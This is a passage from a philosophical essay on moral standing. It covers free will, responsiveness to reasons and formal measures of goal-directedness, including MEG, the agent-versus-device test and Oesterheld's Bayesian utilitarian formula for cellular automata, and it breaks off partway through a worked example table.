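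That page links will with purpose, as Oesterheld's fourth step requires, but it does not give a continuous version of free will. Wolfram gives one in a separate note, which relates the amount of free will in a decision to the amount of computation needed to reach it, without reference to goals. Oddly, by this measure, a woman who jumps into a river to save a child without stopping to think would have less free will than a chess program that examines a billion positions before making a move.

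The physicist Seth Lloyd gives a more exact argument that any general method of predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the decider it predicts. Suppose that deciders must answer yes or no within a time limit, and that silence counts as no. Number the deciders and the problems, and let f(d, k) be decider d's answer to problem k. If some method could calculate every f(d, k) within the same limit, we could build a decider, g, that answers each problem k with the opposite of f(k, k). Since g also keeps to the limit, it is one of the numbered deciders. Its answer to the problem with its own number, f(g, g), would then have to be the opposite of f(g, g). This is impossible, so no method can calculate every answer within the limit.

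Lloyd thinks the theorem explains why people feel free, because in general they cannot know what they will decide until they have decided it. It does not imply that every decision is hard to predict. For example, he used to study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would. A choice can therefore be predictable to some people but not others, which makes predictability an awkward basis for moral standing.

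From these results, Lloyd derives a test that a system gives to itself:

- Am I a decider, meaning something that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision?
- Could a computer, in principle, simulate the way I decide?
- Can I model my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least in part?
- Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A system that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last will probably believe that it has free will. A device built to print "yes, yes, yes, no" regardless of whether the answers are true would be cheating. A thermostat is a decider, but it fails the test because it has only two internal states and cannot model itself. Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system seems to meet all the conditions, provided it can get more memory when it needs it. It allocates memory and processing time to other programs and to itself,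 and it must run its algorithms to determine what it will allocate.

Lloyd does not offer his test as a criterion of moral standing, and he says that passing it does not imply consciousness. It would be a very bad criterion, because the phone would pass and a newborn, who cannot ask herself any of the questions, would fail.

### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed another compatibilist account in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask whether the process that led to an action responds to reasons. If a clerk who stays late to finish a report would have left on hearing a fire alarm, her staying was under her control in their sense. If a man with a severe compulsion to wash his hands would keep washing them even in scalding water, his washing is not under his control.

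This kind of control is compatible with determinism because it depends on what would happen in different circumstances, not in exactly the same ones. We could study it even in a cellular automaton by putting a pattern in many different surroundings and running the rule each time.

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish recognising a reason from acting on it. For moral responsibility, they require a person to recognise reasons in a regular and intelligible pattern that includes some moral reasons. For action, they require only that the process that led to her action would lead her to act differently in at least one situation where she had sufficient reason to. This allows them to hold weak-willed people responsible, since someone who sees that he should stop drinking but carries on might still have stopped for a large enough reward.

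The abilities to detect reasons and to act on them both come in degrees. We could list many situations in which a system has a good reason to change course, and count how often it detects the reason and how often it acts on it. A dog would score well in situations that involve food and badly in those that involve money. Fischer and Ravizza set a threshold on this scale, but their term "regular" is vague, so there will be children and animals for whom no fact settles whether they have reached it.

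The count also requires us to know which facts give a system reasons to act. A fire alarm gives the clerk a reason to leave because she wants to stay alive, or at least because staying alive is good for her, but it gives a moth no reason to go anywhere. So we must identify a system's aims, or its good, before we can measure how well it responds to reasons. Moral reasons might be an exception, since a murderer has a reason to stop no matter what he wants. But then a universal definition would have to specify in physical terms what a moral reason is, which is even harder.

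As a criterion of moral standing, Fischer and Ravizza's account has the same weakness as Kant's. They wanted to know whom we can hold responsible, but someone whose compulsion makes him unresponsive to reasons can still be wronged.

### Making moral judgements

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders define moral agency in a way that does not require a mind. They first choose a level of description, which is a list of the features an observer considers. At that level, a system is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. Its conduct is good while the listed features stay within a certain threshold and bad if they cross it.

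Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on the level at which it is described. An observer who sees only the games played by a program that learns noughts and crosses will find that it adapts, because it changes its strategy after losing. A programmer who reads the code will find only a fixed procedure for updating numbers, which does not adapt. Similarly, nothing in the Game of Life can change the rule that governs the cells, so there are no agents at the level of cells, although there might be some at a coarser level.

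Floridi and Sanders think it harmless that their definition's answer depends on the level of abstraction, because the purpose of an inquiry determines which level is appropriate. But a universal criterion of moral standing has only a physical description to work from, and their definition would give both yes and no for the same structure. They also separate the question of who can act morally from the question of who can be wronged, so their account was never meant to answer the second.

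Their definition leaves judgement itself largely unexplained. Psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include a lack of empathy and remorse, suggests that the ability to judge has separable parts. Robert Blair reported in 1995 that psychopathic prisoners were worse than others at distinguishing acts that are wrong in themselves, such as hitting someone, from acts that are wrong only because of a rule, such as talking in class. They tended to call both kinds wrong whatever the rules were, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed. To prevent this, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) told prisoners that half of the acts were of each kind. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores then did about as well as the rest.

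If moral judgement means correctly telling right acts from wrong ones, many psychopaths can do it, and so can language models, at least well enough to satisfy readers. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated ethical advice from the model GPT-4o as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from the *New York Times* ethics column. As with the tests for pain, training on human writing could explain this result even if the model does not care about anyone.

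If moral judgement also requires caring, psychopaths may lack it. Yet a guard who tortures a psychopath wrongs him, just as he would wrong any other prisoner. Requiring caring could therefore exclude people who clearly have moral standing, but without that requirement, a program that only produces text might qualify. Moral judgement fails as a criterion on both readings, even before anyone tries to define it physically.

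A criterion of moral standing based on correct moral judgement would also be circular. To check whether a system judges correctly, we must know how it should treat others. That depends on which of them have moral standing, which is what the criterion was supposed to determine.

### Exact definitions and the role of goals

Oesterheld's third step was that the usual yes-or-no criteria are hard to define exactly and universally in physical terms. The power to do otherwise is a counterexample if we take this literally, because its definition is exact and applies to every physical system. But under that definition nobody has the power in a deterministic world, and even the blocks have it in a noisy one. Oesterheld could fairly answer that he was writing about the properties people have in mind, and that nobody has this one in mind. Responsiveness to reasons is closer to what people mean by free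 will, and moral judgement is closer to what Kant thought the dog lacked. Both support the third step, because to apply them we must first find the reasons or the moral concepts in a physical description.

The fourth step, that graded versions often involve goal-directed behaviour, fits responsiveness to reasons very well. A thermostat responds to one consideration, a dog to many and the clerk to many more, and in each case we have to know what the system is trying to achieve. The step also fits moral judgement to the extent that judging involves caring. We could measure how much a being cares about others by how much it will give up to spare them, much as the bumblebee experiment measured how much sugar it took for bees to accept heat. But neither the accuracy of a system's moral verdicts nor Wolfram's amount of computation need depend on the system's goals.

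Even if free will and moral judgement are understood in terms of goals, it does not follow that either gives a being standing. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has explored whether autonomy without consciousness could do so, but a newborn has very little autonomy and can still be wronged. Some things are good or bad for the newborn, as they are for the dog and the clerk. Korsgaard traces this to the fact that animals stay alive partly by making what is good for them the goal of their actions.

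## What goal-directed behaviour is and how it is measured

An animal's goals are easy to recognise in a film of the animal but hard to find in a list of its atoms. Basing moral standing on goals requires a definition that can identify them from such a list. Five cases are useful for testing proposed definitions: a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, a thermostat, a bacterium that swims towards food, a chess program and a person. A good definition should exclude the ball, include the person and give a sensible result for the other three.

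### Feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was unsuccessful, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between its present state and a goal. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) developed the idea. A homing torpedo has feedback because signals from the target ship correct its course. When a snake strikes at a frog, it cannot adjust to the frog's movements once the strike has begun, so the strike has a target but no feedback.

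Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a thing's output as any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input as any outside event that changes the thing. They studied only how outputs relate to inputs and ignored internal structure. Their account therefore applies to any material, as a universal definition must, but it has trouble with the ball. Let x be the ball's distance from the bottom of a bowl of thick syrup. The ball moves inwards at a speed roughly proportional to x:

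dx/dt = −kx

Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and 20 degrees, and suppose that a thermostat increases the heating or cooling as x grows. The temperature then follows the same equation as the ball. One way to distinguish the two is that the thermostat has a sensor that sends a signal, while the ball has only its weight. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early text on cybernetics, similarly stresses that information, not energy, goes round the loop in a feedback system. Requiring a signal is a reasonable way to exclude the ball, but it relies on the internal structure that the 1943 method leaves out.

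### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), and later the philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to identify goal-directed behaviour by how it responds to change. On this approach, such behaviour is persistent, meaning that the system compensates for disturbances, and plastic, meaning that it can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. A dog that finds one gate shut and tries another shows both properties.

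The ball in the bowl is a problem here too, because it reaches the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a push. Nagel responded by requiring that a disturbance and the response to it be independent, meaning that the laws of nature would allow either without the other. A person shivers when she gets cold, but her muscles could have stayed still at the same temperature. The force on the ball, by contrast, depends only on its weight and the slope beneath it, so the force cannot vary while the ball stays in the same place. Nagel's requirement excludes the ball only if we treat the bowl as fixed, because a bowl with a different shape could change the force on the ball at the same position.

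The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different problem in 1959. A cat may crouch for an hour beside a mousehole with no mouse in it. The cat is trying to catch a mouse, but its behaviour cannot be tending towards catching a mouse that doesn't exist. The natural explanation is that the cat believes there is a mouse in the hole, but a definition in terms of persistence and plasticity doesn't mention beliefs.

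### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's account includes beliefs as well as goals. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer or evolution intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs. We then predict that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and goals if this method reliably predicts its behaviour.

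*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict the whole path of a falling stone, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. For a program that plays the board game Go, a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

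The three definitions treat the five cases roughly as follows:

| Case | Feedback | Persistence and plasticity | Intentional stance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball in a bowl | only if no signal is needed | only without Nagel's remedy | adds nothing |
| Thermostat | yes | yes, within narrow limits | adds very little |
| Bacterium | yes | yes | adds a little |
| Chess program | loosely | yes | adds a great deal |
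| Person | often | yes | hard to do without |

The bacterium *E. coli* alternates between swimming straight and tumbling into a random new direction. It compares the concentration of food with that of a few seconds earlier and delays tumbling while the concentration rises. We can predict where the bacterium will end up by assuming that it is after food, but this simple rule also predicts its zigzag route. A chess program has no sensor that measures its distance from checkmate, so it has feedback only in the loose sense that it adjusts to its opponent's moves. But it is extremely plastic, because it can find a way to win against many different defences.

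The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, puts a thermostat, a chess engine and a human on a scale of increasing agency and asks what increases. Part of the answer may be how much can change before the system stops succeeding. A thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater chills the room it was supposed to warm, and the colder the room gets, the more it runs the air conditioner. A person who found that the heating knob now made the room colder would soon turn it the other way.

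Philosophers disagree about whether goals in Dennett's sense are real. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take his view to be roughly that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Dennett himself was less sceptical. He held that we can choose whether to adopt the stance but not whether it works. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, and argued that they would still miss something real if they failed to see that a phone call, a letter and a nod could all be ways of ordering the same shares.

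### The triviality problem

It works too easily if we place no limits on the goals. Take any system, record everything it does, and define a utility function as follows:

U = 1 if the system does exactly what it did, and U = 0 otherwise.

Any system maximises this function perfectly. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give the example of a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock. A utility function that assigns zero to every outcome is also consistent with any behaviour, because a system with that function has nothing to gain by doing one thing rather than another.

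Beliefs make goals even harder to infer from behaviour, because we can often explain the same behaviour by a different goal combined with a different belief. A man who walks away from the station may want to go home and know the way, or he may want to catch a train and be wrong about where the station is. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, we cannot infer both a system's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone, even in principle.

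A useful measure must therefore discount contrived goals. One method is to penalise goals that take a long time to describe. The rigged utility function above has to list everything the system did, so it is no shorter than the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Another is to allow only goals about outcomes in the world, not the system's own movements. A third is to test whether the system achieves a goal more reliably than by chance.

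Xu and Rivera use a form of this third method that does not require knowing the system's goal. They take a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, and compare how likely it is to be picked in two ways. The first way picks a policy completely at random. The second picks a random set of rewards and then a policy that is nearly the best at collecting them. If a policy is ten times as likely to be picked the second way as the first, its goal-directedness is 10.

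They tested the idea by training a program to tell the two kinds of policy apart in 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy made the system stay where it was. Random policies often do this, while policies that pursue rewards tend to keep more states within reach. This clue is only an indirect sign of a goal, and it could mislead us about a system whose goal is to stay where it is.

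### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's question into a calculation that compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. On the "device" explanation, the system responds to its immediate circumstances according to a fixed table. On the "agent" explanation, it is trying to bring something about. Oesterheld had already combined the intentional stance with Bayes' rule for cellular automata, but Orseau and colleagues give specific models of how agents and devices behave. Their method has four steps.

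1. Record the system's inputs and outputs over time.
2. Calculate how probable those outputs would be if the system were a device, averaging over all the devices under consideration.
3. Calculate how probable they would be if it were an agent, averaging over the candidate goals and over different rates of mistakes.
4. Apply Bayes' rule. If D and A are the probabilities from steps 2 and 3, and we thought both explanations equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + D).

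In their experiments, a triangle moved around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. A device could take account of only two things, the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four possible moves, this gives 24 situations, and so 4^24, or about 280 trillion, different tables. An agent had to have one of four goals, each of which was to reach a particular balloon. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves. The likelihoods that they report imply these odds:

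| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Went in circles for 25 steps | device | over 250 million to 1 |
| Followed the walls, turning whenever it met one | device | about 100 billion to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 were enough | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Made for one balloon, then turned towards another | agent | about 700 trillion to 1 |
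| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

Most of these results match what a person would say. Perhaps surprisingly, the clumsy journey is better evidence of a goal than the direct one. A simple table can also produce a short, direct journey, but few tables would take the triangle along a long, complicated route to a balloon. The random walk is a near tie because neither explanation predicts it.

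The results depend heavily on which agents the experimenters considered. The odds for the triangle that seemed to change its mind come from a model in which agents sometimes switch goals. If every agent must keep a single goal, the same likelihoods favour a device by about a trillion to one. The triangle that followed the walls might have counted as an agent if avoiding walls had been a candidate goal, although a short table would still have explained its behaviour well.

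Orseau and colleagues also describe a universal version that includes every device a computer could simulate. It gives a device whose shortest description is n bits long a prior weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. But a device description can always include a general program for simulating agents, so the device explanation can score worse than the agent explanation by at most a fixed amount, set by the length of that program. A prior that also penalises slow computation avoids this, but it risks making everything look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the computation agents use to plan. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description. This is sensible, but no fact about the system determines that the penalty should be doubled rather than tripled.

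### Goal-directedness in bits

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a particular utility function than by guessing at random.

To calculate it, they first need to derive predictions of behaviour from the utility function. They allow for imperfect systems, since a clumsy agent can still have a goal. For each average level of utility that a system could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies range from perfect pursuit of the goal, through pure chance, to perfect avoidance of it. They then pick the policy that best predicts what the system does and compare its accuracy with that of random guessing.

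Suppose that a system chooses once between a rewarded option and an unrewarded one, and takes the rewarded option with probability p. If our model predicts that option with probability q, its average advantage over a coin flip, in bits, is

p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q) + 1

The final 1 is there because a coin flip has an average score of −1. The advantage is greatest when q = p, so

MEG = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

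For p = 0.8, this is 1 − 0.258 − 0.464, or about 0.28 bits. The other cases work in the same way:

| Probability of choosing the reward | MEG in bits | Signed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues work through a similar example, in which a mouse moves towards or away from a piece of cheese. They use natural logarithms, so they get 0.19 for a probability of 0.8 and 0.69 for certainty. Dividing by 0.693 converts their figures to bits.

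A system that takes the reward 20 per cent of the time scores as highly as one that takes it 80 per cent of the time, because both are equally far from chance. Avoidance counts because a mouse that reliably avoids cheese is unlikely to be doing so by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who prefers to count avoidance as negative can multiply the score by −1 whenever the system does worse than chance. A theory that used the measure to work out what is good for a being would need this signed version.

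One advantage of MEG is that doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, which matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. Another is that a system scores zero for any goal that its actions cannot affect. We can also interpret the score as an amount of evidence. Ten perfect choices between two options give 10 bits, which makes the goal 1,024 times as good an explanation as chance. The maximum score rises with the number of options, so one perfect choice among four gives 2 bits.

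MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated agent in a four-by-ten grid. The agent had to get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff, while the wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. As they made its moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, even the best policies scored lower for the goal of reaching it, because a larger target is easier to hit by accident. The score stayed high when they allowed for other goals. This was because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, so it seemed to have the narrower goal of reaching those squares.

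The ball in the bowl also scores well on MEG. Suppose we release it on the left or the right with equal probability and treat the direction it rolls as its choice. It always rolls towards the middle, just as a hungry mouse always moves towards the cheese, so it scores a full bit. MEG excludes the ball only if we decide in advance that rolling is not a choice. The method of Orseau and colleagues handles this case better because it compares the goal with a mechanical rule, and "roll downhill" predicts the ball's movement very well. But "move towards the smell of cheese" also predicts the mouse's movement well, so a mouse that makes only one simple choice would not look much like an agent either.

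We could instead ask whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed defining agents this way in 2023. A mouse might learn to turn left if turning right stopped leading to the cheese, but a ball would roll downhill whatever the effects.

Experiments on rats show why it matters to test a system in changed circumstances. In a 1981 study, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave some of the rats pellets away from the lever, followed by a drug that made them ill. Back at the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, these rats pressed less than the others, so they had apparently been pressing to get pellets. Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing anyway, which suggests that pressing had become a habit. Before the pellets lost their appeal,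 rats with either amount of training pressed the lever and got sugar, so MEG could have given them the same score. MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG describes behaviour only in the circumstances observed, and that changing those circumstances might help to separate real goals from apparent ones.

### Whether an objective measure is possible

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their most important argument is that the same behaviour fits goals described at many levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or just to stop feeling hungry. We could rule out some of these by offering it bread, but every description can be made more specific. For example, the mouse may want cheese only if it can get it within a minute. No finite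 set of observations could rule out every such variation.

They also argue that current measures work only in simple cases. If two mice choose at the same moment and each cares what the other does, predicting what one will do requires predicting what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it, and so on. The calculations quickly become impractical. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the measures to real animals, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure, since some things exist that nobody can calculate, such as the exact path of every molecule in a cup of tea.

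Some of their other examples are less convincing. They imagine a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and point out that its behaviour is already the best available to it. MEG gives the stone a score of zero, which is the right result for a measure of evidence. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a second program could not tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network. This result does not refute Xu and Rivera's experiments on language models, which used the activity inside the networks rather than the connection strengths, and tried to detect how a model had been trained rather than which task it had learned.

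The best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is that a measure can be relative and still be exact. Once we specify the system, its options and the candidate goals, everyone who calculates MEG correctly will get the same value. Speed is also relative. A seated train passenger may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and zero relative to the train, and both figures are exact. Rajcic and Søgaard do not reject this use. They say that the measures are not fundamentally misguided, but that each one describes how well a model fits a system rather than a property the system has on its own.

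Abel and colleagues also treat agency as relative. They argue that we can determine whether something is an agent only relative to a reference frame, which consists of four choices:

- **Where the system ends.** When a person feels her way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings.
- **What causes its actions.** A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not knock itself down. How we draw this distinction depends on which variables we include in our account of the causes.
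- **Which goals are meaningful.** We need some principle for dismissing the rock that wants to look like a rock.
- **What counts as adapting.** A system that always responds to the same input in the same way adapts if any change in its output is enough, but not if its rule has to change.

The analogy with speed is limited. Someone who knows the passenger's speed relative to the train, and the train's speed relative to the track, can work out her speed relative to the track. No such rule converts agency from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues leave even a precise definition of a frame to future work. The relativity also matters more in ethics, because it would be strange if the same kick wronged a mouse relative to one list of candidate goals but not relative to another. Even with an exact answer for each list, a theory of moral standing therefore needs a reason to choose one list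 over the others.

### Looking for agency inside the system

If behaviour is compatible with too many goals, a system's internal organisation might narrow them down. Brett Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. They propose to classify systems by how they process information:

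- A Class I system reacts to its present input and has no memory.
- A Class II system also has a memory, but the rule by which it responds is fixed.
- In a Class III system, the rule itself changes because of what the system has done.

They think only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to the class is not enough. In simulations, they compared three simple devices. The response of a Class I switch depended only on its present setting and input. A Class II component, whose electrical resistance depended on past inputs, repeated the same cycle. A Class III version adjusted its own sensitivity, so its cycle slowly drifted.

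The measurements are clear, but a system's class depends on how we describe it. Kagan and colleagues list an ordinary on/off thermostat in Class I and a "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, although engineers commonly use both names for the same kind of device. The difference between Class II and Class III also depends on the description. Whenever a system's rule changes, we can treat the current rule as part of the system's memory and say that a higher, fixed rule updates it. Described this way, every Class III system is a Class II system. Floridi and Sanders's definition of an agent depends on the level of description in the same way, and Abel and colleagues described the same choice about what counts as adapting.

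López-Díaz and Gershenson look for a different kind of organisation, and they separate four conditions that people often treat as one. A system is autonomous if it rebuilds the structures that keep it going. It is goal-directed if its activity favours its own continued existence. It has agency if it also anticipates possible futures and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. It is open-ended if it can change what counts as success for it. They do not think systems must meet these conditions in a fixed order, and they treat each one as something to test by experiment.

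On this account, a bacterium has goals that don't depend on any observer's interests, while the ball and the thermostat have none. But the account defines goals much more narrowly than the measures do. A chess program does nothing to maintain itself, so it would not be goal-directed however well it played. A person on hunger strike pursues a goal that endangers her survival. López-Díaz and Gershenson can say that she meets their fourth condition, because she sets her own standard of success, but we still cannot identify her goal by asking what keeps her alive.

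A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which Levine explains, connects behaviour with what a system must in some sense know. Imagine a doctor who chooses between two treatments. A hidden condition determines which one works, and we can set the probability, α, that the condition is present. Suppose that treatment A cures a fraction a of patients without the condition, that treatment B cures a fraction b of those with it, and that neither helps anyone else. A doctor who wants to cure as many patients as possible should switch from A to B when

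(1 − α)a = αb

If she switches at α = 2/3, she is acting as if A were twice as effective on A's patients as B is on B's. We can recover the causal model implicit in her choices by repeating this kind of test. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost any system that chooses well under a wide enough range of such changes, the system's choices determine an accurate model of the relevant causes.

The theorem fits the idea that agents differ from thermostats in how much change they can cope with. But it assumes we already know what the system is trying to achieve, and it does not show whether or how the model exists inside the system. It is therefore more useful for finding out what a known agent believes than for determining whether something is an agent.

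### Boundaries, goals and priors

Because goal-directedness comes in degrees, it avoids one difficulty with yes-or-no criteria. If a surgeon removes a brain's neurons one by one, a measure of goal-directedness can fall gradually, so nobody has to identify the neuron whose loss changed the answer from yes to no. The formulas are also exact, unlike most definitions of life or personhood. But they need inputs that a physical description does not supply, and choosing those inputs brings back much of the original difficulty.

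The choice of prior matters because evidence can bring people with different priors into agreement only when the competing explanations make different predictions. For any agent, a device with an enormous table of the agent's responses would behave in exactly the same way in every situation. No observation could favour the goal over the table as an explanation, so our preference will always depend on how we weigh a short goal against a long table. Any reasonable weighting favours the goal for a person and a mechanical explanation for a falling stone, but for thermostats and bacteria, which are closer to the middle, the answer may depend on the weighting.

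The choice of candidate goals can distort the score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a system can score misleadingly low if we leave out the goal it is pursuing. If we include goals about the system's own actions, however, every system with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score. We can exclude such goals, but some people have them, such as a dancer who wants to perform a step correctly. The score also depends on how finely we divide the options. A mouse that always goes in the correct direction scores 1 bit if we count two directions and 2 bits if we count four. Anyone who made moral standing proportional to the score would have to explain why the mouse matters twice as much under the second description.

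The choice of boundary is the hardest of the three. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs, and MEG requires someone to specify which variables are the decisions. This seems easy with a mouse, because it has a skin and moves as a unit. In a crowded region of the Game of Life, no such boundary is given, and the number of possible systems is enormous. Even where the parts are easy to see, it may be unclear what counts as the whole. When a colony of ants moves to a new nest, we can predict a good deal either by treating each ant as pursuing its own small goals or by treating the colony as looking for a better home. Both descriptions may succeed by every measure discussed here. A utilitarian who wants to add up the satisfaction of goals still has to decide whether to count the ants, the colony or both.

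## Deriving preferences from physical structures: Oesterheld's formula

Oesterheld's formula counts individual ants, their colony and every other collection of parts. Each one matters to the extent that having a goal would explain it, so nobody has to decide beforehand which are agents. Earlier formulas for utilitarianism started from a list of agents.

### Harsanyi's given individuals

John Harsanyi set out the best-known of these formulas in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He asks us to choose between two social systems as if we had an equal chance of ending up in any of a society's n positions. If U₁ is the utility of the person in the first position, and so on, a rational chooser will pick the system with the highest expected utility:

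(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Someone who chooses in this way cannot favour their own position, so Harsanyi regards the choice as a moral judgement. His second argument starts from weaker assumptions. Suppose that each person's preferences, and those of the person making the moral judgement, obey the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. Suppose also that the person making the judgement ranks A above B whenever somebody prefers A and nobody prefers B. Harsanyi proved that moral value must then be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with positive weights. If we treat everyone alike, the weights are equal.

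Both arguments begin with n people who already have preferences. Harsanyi explains how we could measure those preferences by observing what risks people take. A man who pays $5 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000 must think that gaining $1,000 matters at least 1,000 times as much as losing $5. To compare one person with another, we imagine being in the other person's position, with their tastes and upbringing, and assume that they would react much as we would. Harsanyi calls this assumption the similarity postulate and admits that no observation could verify it. The method works well enough when a family has one nut left at the end of a trip and must decide who needs it most. To apply it to a glider in the Game of Life, we would first have to decide whether a glider has a position we could imagine being in.

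In their introduction to the book, Sen and Williams complain that utilitarianism treats people merely as the places where utility is found, much as a study of national petrol consumption treats petrol tanks. Oesterheld's problem comes earlier, because Harsanyi assumes that we already know where utility is found and how much there is.

### From a structure to its goals

A structure is again a finite set of cells together with their states. The notation str@i means that the structure str exists at time step i. A history, h, is the complete sequence of world states. A utility function, u, assigns a number to every possible history. Since a history includes everything that ever happens, u can depend on the structure's own survival, a pattern far away, or events long after the structure is gone.

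To find out what a very odd organism wanted, Oesterheld suggests, we might put it in various environments and see what it brought about. But we would not conclude that it wanted to increase entropy, or disorder, just because entropy rose wherever we put it, since entropy rises almost everywhere anyway. We would also be suspicious of a very complicated goal that happened to fit everything the organism did. He uses Bayes' theorem to take account of both points:

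P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i)

The terms have these meanings:

- P(u) is the prior, or how plausible u is as a goal before we look at the structure.
- P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would put this structure in these cells at step i.
- P(str@i) is the overall probability of the structure. We get it by multiplying P(str@i | u) by P(u) for every utility function and adding up the results.
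- P(u | str@i) is the posterior, which says how far u counts as the structure's goal.

Oesterheld treats "this structure has the goal u" as equivalent to "someone with the goal u chose this structure" because the second statement describes a process that could have produced what we see, even though nobody actually chose the structure. The formula reverses Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system's behaviour from its goals, by inferring the goals from the structure.

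The formula handles the entropy case because, when almost any structure would serve a goal equally well, the chooser's probabilities are spread thinly over all of them, and no structure gets much credit for serving it. To deal with complicated goals, Oesterheld suggests a prior that favours utility functions with short descriptions in some programming language, much like the one Orseau and colleagues describe for devices.

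A posterior of 0.3 means that the goal has a weight of 0.3 in the structure's welfare, not that we are 30% sure the structure has the goal. Oesterheld says that the structure is all there is, and that it has no "true intentions" for us to be right or wrong about. No further experiment could therefore reveal whether the structure "really" had the goal. Although the posterior is calculated as a probability, it is a degree in the sense illustrated by the example of fish.

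The welfare of a structure is the sum, over all utility functions, of each function's weight multiplied by the number it gives to the actual history:

U(str@i) = Σᵤ P(u | str@i) × u(h)

The value of the whole history is the sum of this quantity over every structure at every time step:

V(h) = Σᵢ Σₛₜᵣ Σᵤ P(u | str@i) × u(h)

Preference utilitarianism then says that we should bring about the history with the highest total.

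Since Oesterheld's formula adds up time steps, a goal that someone holds for thirty years has more weight than one she holds for ten. Her goals also continue to matter after her death, because they apply to the entire history. The formula counts a structure's goal of harming others like any other goal, whereas Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy and malice from social utility.

### An illustration with four structures

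Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch of cells can contain only four structures, A, B, C and D, and that there are only two utility functions. One is constant, giving every history the same number, so a chooser who had it would not care what happened. Its prior is 0.9. The other is the goal "keep cell X on", with a prior of 0.1. A chooser with the constant function picks each structure with probability 0.25. A chooser with the goal picks A with probability 0.7, because A is good at keeping X on, and each of the others with probability 0.1.

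| | A | B, C or D |
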